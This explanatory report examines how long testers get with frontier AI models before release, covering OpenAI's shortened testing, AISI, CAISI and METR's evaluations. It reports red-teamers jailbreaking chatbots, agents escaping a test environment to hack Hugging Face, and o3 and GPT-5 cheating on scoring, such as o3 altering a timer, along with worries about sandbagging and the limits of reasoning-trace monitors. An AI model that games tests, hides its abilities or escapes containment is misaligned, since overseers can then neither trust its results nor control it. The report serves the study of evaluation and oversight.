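# Short testing windows before the release of frontier AI models

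## Testing before release: who does it and with what access

Pre-release testing examines a new frontier AI model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour before the public can use it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the successive versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Private research groups and government institutes check part of the work or add their own tests, often getting the model only weeks or days before its launch. The time between a tester's first access and the release is called the testing window.

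The length of the testing window before release limits what testers can find and what the developer can still fix. Two official texts specify a length: a US order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access, and a European norm provides for 20 business days. For most of the time since 2023, however, developers have set the length case by case.

### From the end of training to release

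A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse dangerous requests. Engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. The later training can continue until shortly before launch, so outside testers may work on a version that the public never gets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, note that evaluators typically use development checkpoints when they test before release.

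The company's own staff test checkpoints from early on, partly to see whether training is going well. Once there is a candidate for release, staff run their main safety tests on it and the company gives outsiders access, usually through an API (a connection that lets testers' software send prompts and receive answers). After the outsiders report their findings, managers weigh the results against the company's safety rules and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first, begin with a small group of users (a staged release) or wait. The developer usually publishes a system card with the model, which reports the tests and their results and may include a summary of the outside findings.

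In practice these steps overlap. Training may continue while outsiders test the model, and a developer that switches to a newer checkpoint has to judge whether the earlier results still apply.

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), argued for testing models throughout their lives, not only just before release. It suggested testing when a model in training outperforms the best existing models, when a developer adds tools such as web search after release, and when outsiders find new ways to get more capability out of a model. But the days before release are a developer's last chance to act on a finding before the public has the model.

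### What the tests measure and what they need

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or give expert help with a pathogen. The quickest kind is automated. Testers give the model a long set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by specialists. Agent evaluations take more preparation. Testers connect the model to tools and have it work through a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise where it must find a hidden item in a target computer system. AISI also has specialists probe models by hand and runs human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are the most direct test of whether a model would help someone do harm, but AISI considers them too slow to cover every subject of concern.

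A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out, known as elicitation, includes rewording prompts, adjusting settings, adding tools and training the model further on the subject. AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. A version of the model without safeguards is the most useful for this kind of test, because refusals hide ability. Testers who get only the safeguarded version have to spend part of their time getting past the safeguards.

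Tests of safeguards require the opposite, a system as close as possible to the public version, with its refusal training and filters in place. Red-teamers, who try to make a model or its safeguards fail, then attack it. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter watched AISI staff ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, and the team sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team had recently broken the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. One such success proves a weakness, but a failed attempt proves much less because more time or another method might have worked. After a success, the developer needs time to repair the safeguard, and the testers need time to attack it again.

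Testers also examine whether the model itself deceives its users, oversteps its instructions or secretly pursues goals that nobody gave it. They build situations in which the model could misbehave, run each one many times and read the records. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave an example to the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake on the way, which a tester finds only by going through every step. The results are harder to trust when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, because it may behave differently once the test is over.

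How closely testers can examine a model depends on their access to it. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, testers see only the model's outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings. With white-box access, they see the full model, its training data and the development documents.

Testers can start measuring capabilities on an unfinished checkpoint and get a fair first idea of the finished model. Safeguards and conduct depend on the last rounds of training and on filters that may be ready only just before launch, so tests of these most need the final version but tend to have the least time with it.

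### Three clocks

When a company or newspaper says how long a test lasted, it can mean any of three things. The testing window is the number of calendar days from the testers' first access to the model's release. Testing days are the working days on which testers run tests. Response time is the period between the delivery of the findings and the release, which is the only time the developer can change the model in response to those findings.

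The figures can differ widely. For example, suppose a developer gives an outside tester access on Monday the 1st and releases the model on Monday the 15th.

| Date | What happens | Testing days so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 | The developer grants access, but the login works only in the evening | 0 |
| Tue 2 | The testers connect their software and sort out usage limits | 0 |
| Wed 3 to Fri 5 | The testers run tests on the first checkpoint | 3 |
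| Sat 6 and Sun 7 | Weekend | 3 |
| Mon 8 | The developer replaces the checkpoint, and the testers set up again | 3 |
| Tue 9 | The testers run tests on the new checkpoint | 4 |
| Wed 10 | The testers check their results and write them up | 4 |
| Thu 11 | The developer receives the findings | 4 |
| Fri 12 | The developer's staff discuss them and decide | 4 |
| Sat 13 and Sun 14 | Weekend | 4 |
| Mon 15 | Release | 4 |

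The testing window was two weeks, but the testers had only four days of testing, one of them on the later checkpoint. The developer and the testers could therefore truthfully give different figures for the length of outside testing. The developer had four calendar days to respond to the findings, with only one full working day between their delivery and the release. If it tightened a filter on the Friday, nobody outside the company tested the change before launch.

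AISI has given real durations for comparison. It described a tiered pilot scheme in which it moves to slower tests only if quicker ones find something worrying. The light tier consists of automated tests across many subjects and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The standard tier adds manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, and its tests take one to two weeks. The elevated tier, with full expert red-teaming and possibly an uplift study, can take several weeks. The fortnight in the invented example would therefore leave time only for the light tier with its checks and reporting. If those tests found something worrying, there would be no time left to follow it up, even though AISI rates the light tier's accuracy as low and uses the standard tier for "meaningful conclusions". These durations are only a guide, because AISI called the tiers an ideal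 that it was still working towards.

### The outside testers

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring models' ability to carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's. Hurel and colleagues place both in a young field of private evaluators, which also includes Irregular, a firm that focuses on cybersecurity.

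AISI is a larger tester, backed by the UK government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The New York Times reported that in May 2026 it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. It has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models. It shares its findings with the developers, publishes some of its research and keeps much of the rest within government. AISI does not claim to certify systems as safe, and has said that the science was too immature for outside tests to do so.

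The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). By mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's task as unclassified evaluation of risks to national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

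The U.S. AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* promised the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and new terms for the older partnerships. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which capability evaluations need. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Neither announcement mentions a minimum length of access.

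### Budget, staff and the halt in publications

The centre is small for this work. AP reported in November 2026 that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. CNN put its annual funding at less than $15 million and its staff at roughly 30. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives about $15 million for the year, counting $10 million appropriated by Congress and part of another $10 million that a federal technology fund lent over two years. It says AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Both funding comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year, so the £360 million must cover several years.

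Transformer also reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's work, because it may report its findings privately. But a team of 30 that has to cover several developers will be stretched when two launches fall in the same fortnight.

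Since June 2026 outsiders have also seen less of what the centre finds. White House officials told it to stop publishing model assessments and to take down the May announcement, according to unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Internal testing continued. In August, according to AP, Congress began asking about the lack of published results, but Senator Ted Budd's office had already announced his letter to the White House on 30 June, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

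In November, AP reported that the centre had no permanent leader. The government had dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

AP's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is slightly too broad. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and the centre completed it on 8 July, after the halt. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance that the centre and two security agencies issued in October on what to do when an AI agent escapes its operator's control. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*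 (2026) opened a draft on uplift studies for comment on 24 November, two weeks after AP's article. The public appears to have lost the centre's findings on new American models, and with them a check on the developers' system cards.

### The terms of access

Access to unreleased models in the United States and Britain has depended on the developers' consent. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first American agreements as not legally binding, and CAISI still works through voluntary ones. According to Transformer, neither the AI companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to heed CAISI's findings.

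Under such arrangements, the developer largely decides which checkpoint a tester gets, when, with or without safeguards, and how much of the model's internals the tester may examine. Companies have reason to be cautious, because a thief could get in through an evaluator's account. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials among the risks. They describe a deadlock in which developers restrict access for security and evaluators then lack the information they need to assess the model effectively. Private evaluators are in the weaker position because, as AP points out, the large AI companies can limit their access or do without their evaluations altogether.

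## OpenAI from GPT-4 to o3: internal testing reported cut from months to days

Most of what the public knows about how long OpenAI spends on its own testing comes from employees and outside testers who talked to reporters. They said testing took about six months for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), one week for GPT-4o (May 2024) and "just days" for the models of spring 2025, including o3 (April 2025). Almost all of them spoke anonymously, but a company representative confirmed the week for GPT-4o, and in 2025 OpenAI defended its faster testing rather than denying it.

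### GPT-4: about six months

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which retold an April 2025 Financial Times report. That report made the figure widely known two years after the model's release. A person who knew the process said the tests revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months.

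This is the best argument for long tests in any of the press accounts, since a team that stopped after a week would have missed those capabilities. The accounts do not explain why the discovery took two months, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to later models. If the testers spent most of that time inventing their tests, a later team could repeat them in days. But if they needed it to learn how to get dangerous answers out of an unfamiliar model, later teams would need that time again whenever a model worked in a new way. o3 arguably did, since it is a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

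The six months are also hard to use as a baseline because OpenAI had no formal protocol for such tests at the time. It announced the preparedness team, which would run them, in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release. The six months of 2023 and the single week of 2024 therefore cover different sets of tests.

### GPT-4o: one week in spring 2024

In July 2024, The Washington Post described the testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing new models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. If the risks were high enough, the framework called for outside auditors and human evaluators, including biologists with postdoctoral experience.

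Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush these tests. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. But the employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of them claimed that a dangerous model had been released. They objected that the company had treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

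OpenAI responded through a member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, and a spokesperson, Lindsey Held. The team member confirmed that the evaluations were done in one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, though he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The week did not include most of the team's preparation, which had taken weeks. The team held dry runs before the model was ready and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start at once.

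He had also agreed with the company's leaders in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without ignoring a bad result, but it could help only if a week of testing was enough to find one.

Preparation could help less with interpreting the findings. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time for this work. OpenAI had therefore cut its response time as well as its testing time.

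Held said that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests and to some multimedia features that OpenAI initially held back to continue its safety work. She said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. The team member said, "This (was) just not the best way to do it."

Two former employees criticised OpenAI's safety work more broadly. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said the company had repeatedly rushed safety work to meet shipping dates. Both spoke under their own names, which gives their criticism some weight, but neither is a source for the length of the GPT-4o tests. Saunders had left in February,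 before those tests took place.

The account also mattered in Washington because OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models before release. In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) wrote that the public had to be able to trust its safety testing, and asked for answers by 13 August. OpenAI's list of safety practices from the same year stated that it tested models internally and externally before release, and that it would not release a model above "medium" risk until safeguards had brought the risk back down. That promise concerned the results of the tests and set no minimum time for testing.

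### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Nine months after the Post's article, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing time further. The article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, appeared on 11 April 2025, shortly before the release of o3. Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on this one report, so their versions are not independent confirmation.

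The paper relied on eight people, whom later articles describe differently. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) calls them familiar with the matter. A ZDNet article, which Jikguard reposted as *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), calls them OpenAI staff or third-party testers who would normally have had "several months". The difference matters because people who are only familiar with the matter may be repeating what colleagues told them, not describing their own deadlines as testers would.

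The eight said that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, and Windows Central links that figure to o3. These recollections are anonymous, but eight are harder to dismiss than one or two. METR's own report on o3 is a firmer source on the time outside testers had.

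Some of the same people complained that testing had become less thorough and that they had fewer resources. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said one person with knowledge of the o3 tests. The retellings contain no figures for staff, money or computing power, so the size of any cut is unknown. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the sources blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They could see the pressure to release, but their account of the leadership's motives is an interpretation.

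A former technical employee also called it bad practice for OpenAI to run safety tests on checkpoints and then release a version that it had developed further. OpenAI agreed that it had tested checkpoints but said they were nearly identical to the final models. The remaining dispute is about how much the last changes matter, and settling it would require running the same tests on both versions.

The most specific complaint was that OpenAI had promised certain tests and apparently not carried them out on its newer models. A determined group trying to make a biological weapon might fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on specialised material, so questioning the ordinary version is not enough to find out whether the model could help them. OpenAI had committed to imitating this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a specially assembled dataset and having outside experts help judge what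 the copy could do, which takes time and money. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models.

This complaint is much stronger than the others because anyone can check it against OpenAI's published reports. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model that preceded o3, mentions a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning. The report gives no such result for newer models. This shows only that OpenAI published no results, and it may have run tests without publishing them. But OpenAI did not claim in its reply that it had, saying instead that there was no standard requirement for procedures such as fine-tuning, that it followed best practice and that it documented its methods openly.

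### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's main answer was that automating some of its tests had made it more efficient and allowed it to shorten the testing period. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

There is a good case for shorter testing periods. Much of a long testing period goes into work that a team has to do only once, such as writing the questions and grading rules and building the practice networks for hacking tests. Software can then run the tests on a new model overnight. Staff can also run the whole set on every checkpoint during training, so the last few days mainly confirm earlier results. On this view, GPT-4's testing took six months partly because OpenAI was starting from nothing. Spending six months on every model would delay useful products and might find little new.

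OpenAI also said that it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and taken steps to reduce those risks. This suggests that it puts the gravest dangers first when time is short. That is reasonable because testers can't examine everything a general-purpose model might do, and a week of testing for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks may prevent more harm than a month spread over dozens of lesser problems.

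Automation speeds up only some tests. An expert in virology still needs hours to probe a model by hand, a human uplift study needs participants, and a fine-tuned copy needs a dataset and someone to judge the results. AISI allows for this in its tiers by adding manual work to the automated tests. OpenAI's efficiency argument therefore explains why its question sets take less time, but not why fine-tuned tests were missing for the newer models.

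### The Preparedness Framework of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which provides for two levels of testing. Automated evaluations, which OpenAI calls scalable, give a quick indication of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. "Deep dives" then check that indication by slower means, such as expert red-teaming and tests by outside groups. The division resembles AISI's tiers and makes OpenAI's position on speed more coherent, because the company can reserve its experts for the models that need them if the automated tests are good at detecting danger. However, the experts may never look for a danger that those tests miss.

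OpenAI also narrowed what it tests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess before release whether a model could manipulate people, for instance to swing an election. It would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models. Critics saw the change as a retreat. One safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, found it reasonable because manipulation is difficult to measure before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

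Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new framework also dropped the requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models. He was glad to see the framework updated, but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The complaint of the week before was that OpenAI had apparently not run these tests on its newer models.

Under its new rules, OpenAI would consider releasing a model that it judged "high risk" if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. A company that relies more on safeguards has good reason to leave more time for testing the final version. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took this as proof that competitive pressure governs its decisions.

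OpenAI decides which models the framework covers. In the same week, the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, cited such cases as evidence that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

People behind the 2025 framework and its defence have since left OpenAI or changed teams. In 2026 the Italian news agency Adnkronos, in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team. The team's biology and cybersecurity experts moved to existing teams. Heidecke had left the company in the preceding weeks.

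### The California lawsuit

Complaints about haste returned in September 2026, this time about the security of the tests themselves. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, two employees had e-mailed executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. Reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took all such concerns seriously but recognized "a need to move faster" on security.

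In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused real damage during a test when they escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents.

Bonta's case is about how safely OpenAI tested its models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that the company failed to "adequately secure and monitor" the testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports further allegations that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up about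 safety.

California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. The state is suing for unfair competition (which includes misleading the public about safety) and public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

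None of these accounts, nor those of AP and Reuters, mentions an allegation that OpenAI shortened its tests. Bonta came closest when he blamed a culture that favours "growth and rapid model development over safety", and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* quotes him as writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". Those are claims about motive, and he could prove them without showing that any test was too short.

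The suit also concerns a danger that longer testing alone would not remove. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and more days in the same environment would have given them more time to get out. Longer testing makes the public safer only if the developer can contain the model during the tests.

OpenAI rejects the accusations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. By then, OpenAI had also shown that it could put safety before a launch date, as the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September.

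### Shorter or weaker?

The accounts show that OpenAI's testing schedule became shorter, though by how much is less certain. OpenAI and its critics agree that testing GPT-4o took one week. For the models of spring 2025, eight people described a period of days, and OpenAI explained why it needed less time. The six months reported for GPT-4 seem to be calendar time, while the week for GPT-4o counts only the days on which staff ran tests. Saying that OpenAI cut testing from six months to a few days therefore compares two different measures of time.

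Showing that the tests became weaker is harder. The most direct proof would be a dangerous ability that a short test missed and a longer one found in the same model. The accounts contain no such case for GPT-4o or o3, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a case would come to light only if someone ran the longer test.

The best evidence of weaker testing is the lack of published fine-tuned tests on newer models, followed by OpenAI's decision to stop requiring them. This does not prove that the deadlines were to blame, since the company may have dropped the tests because of their cost or because it thought them unnecessary. A smaller sign is the Safety Advisory Group's limited time, which OpenAI's own representative confirmed. Fine-tuned testing and the group's work are both slow work for specialists, which automation does little to speed up. OpenAI's testing therefore probably lost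 some depth in these areas, while its automated tests may have lost nothing or even improved.

The California case may produce better evidence. Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) that the exchange of documents before a trial could produce a fuller account of the Hugging Face attack. Those documents might also include test schedules and messages about launch dates. If the two sides settle first, the public may never see them.

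## METR's evaluations of o1-preview, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its findings on four OpenAI models under its own name, so the findings are better evidence of what testers can do in a short time than the anonymous accounts in the press. It had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and about three weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. Over time OpenAI also gave it more information, including the models' written reasoning and answers to questions about things only the company knew. METR had all of this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but still could not get a measurement it trusted, mainly because the model cheated so often.

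### How METR measures what a model can do alone

METR tests a model as an agent. A program called a scaffold gives the model a task, carries out the commands it writes, shows it the results and prompts it for the next step. In its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, METR described a simple scaffold that let the model run commands and Python code and submit an answer. METR ran the model ten times on each of 77 tasks. The shortest task, answering a simple question with Wikipedia, took a person about a minute. One of the longest, removing near-duplicates from a collection of texts, took 23 hours.

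These tasks are easier than the things METR worries about, such as a model committing cybercrime or copying itself to other computers without human help, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Low scores are more informative, because a model that fails the easier tasks probably can't do the dangerous ones, unless the scaffold caused the failures.

METR now summarizes its results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR has a suite of 228 software tasks, assigns each the time a professional needs for it, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The estimated chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.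 When t equals h, the chance is one half. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the figure does not measure how long the model works.

### o1-preview: six days and no upper limit

According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR ended its evaluation on 9 September, and OpenAI released the models on 12 September. The testing window for o1-preview, from access to release, was therefore nine days. METR could test for the first six, which included a weekend, and OpenAI had the last three to respond.

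The early version gave METR an eight-day head start, which it needed because o1-preview was the first reasoning model OpenAI released. In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview and o1-mini struggled to use tools and to react to what happened in the test environment. Yet they seemed better than public models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans and correcting mistakes. METR therefore built a scaffold in which o1-preview and o1-mini advised other models. The resulting agents performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested, in the basic scaffold. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, so more work might have raised it further.

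In METR's earlier work on GPT-4o, reviewers examined 152 failed runs and looked for the most important mistake in each. They blamed 68 failures on real limits of the model, and another 6 needed a fix specific to the task. The other 78 seemed "spurious", meaning that a better scaffold or further training could probably prevent them without tailoring the agent to the task. In one of these, the model filled a command with blank space until the run broke down, which a few lines of error handling could have prevented.

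METR also tried repairing ten of these failures, in which the GPT-4o agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. It went back to that moment in each run and had the model choose again until it avoided the mistake. Four of the runs then succeeded. The trial was small and a person chose which runs to repair, so it doesn't show that 40% of all failures would disappear. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* also warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

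METR judged that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limitations. It reported that the model did not outperform the best public model, but that METR could not "confidently upper-bound" its capabilities. The tests established a minimum for what o1-preview could do but gave no good estimate of the maximum. In tests of AI research skills, the adapted agent made real progress on two of seven difficult tasks. This was somewhat less than the best public model achieved, but slow responses from OpenAI's API made the comparison imprecise.

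Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the upper estimate of its abilities, because users will have months to improve on the testers' scaffold. OpenAI rated o1-preview's autonomy as low because the model failed the main tasks in the company's own tests. METR's result was consistent with that rating but gave it little independent support.

The system card also contains evidence on whether tests of a late checkpoint still hold for the released model, a dispute that came up again with o3. OpenAI ran the same hacking challenges on near-final and final versions of o1-preview, with 12 attempts at each challenge. The near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Both failed every college-level challenge, and OpenAI kept the model's cybersecurity rating at low. The final version did about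 as well as a version without the added safety training, so the last changes may have reduced refusals more than they increased skill. Either way, a tester with only the near-final version would have clearly underestimated the released model's scores.

### o3 and o4-mini: 15 days or three weeks

Seven months later METR tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the models' system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR wrote that it had done the work in "only three weeks", according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an online compilation that miclchen made with an AI model and spot-checked.

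Fifteen working days are exactly three weeks, so OpenAI probably counted working days and METR counted calendar time. METR may instead have had the models for 15 calendar days and spent the rest of the three weeks on analysis and writing. Neither published start and end dates that would settle it. Either way, METR had more time than the "less than a week" that the Financial Times reported for some testers of o3. The two reports don't contradict each other, because different testers may have had different deadlines.

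METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI shared some internal results to help METR interpret its own. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* said the tests covered five tasks from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark for AI research, and a broader suite of almost 200 tasks. The commenter advised against reading much into the results from the five RE-Bench tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both were longer than the time horizons of other public models and exceeded METR's projections from earlier trends.

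These estimates probably understate the models' capabilities. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had done the evaluation in a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds, and that it expected better performance with more elicitation effort. METR had more than twice as much time as it had for o1-preview, which was enough to produce a usable estimate, but its elicitation was again not thorough.

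METR found that o3 tried to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, in roughly 1% of all attempts. One RE-Bench task asked for a faster version of a calculation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 experiments on this task, the model successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by changing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. METR gave such runs a score of zero. Because cheating was rare overall, this choice could hardly affect the overall time horizon, but anyone who looked only at the automated scores for that one task would have badly misjudged the model.

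The cheating made METR more concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities. A model that manipulates a score to achieve a goal might also sandbag if a low score served its purpose. METR saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested deliberate sandbagging, but recognized that the outputs might not reveal it. According to OpenAI's summary, detecting it reliably would probably require studying the model's internal reasoning.

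METR did not consider o3 a significant catastrophic risk, but it wrote that capability testing before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, this is partly because outsiders who test a model only after its training can offer limited assurance of its safety. METR wanted evaluators to test models during development too, check for sandbagging and allow for abilities that their elicitation misses. A longer window just before release would help with only the last two.

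### GPT-5: four weeks, reasoning traces and company assurances

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, according to the calendar that miclchen compiled. The testing window was four weeks, and METR's evaluation took about three of them. OpenAI had six days to consider the preliminary results, twice as long as it had after METR's work on o1-preview.

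For GPT-5, METR's access had changed more than its testing time. METR could now study the model's reasoning traces, the notes that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers. It had another AI model read them for signs of cheating and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. METR had been unable to determine from o3's outputs whether that model was sandbagging.

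Reasoning traces are useful evidence only if models write down what they are really doing. METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. This is encouraging for detecting complicated schemes, which need a lot of reasoning, but less so for simple misbehaviour that a model can carry out without writing anything down.

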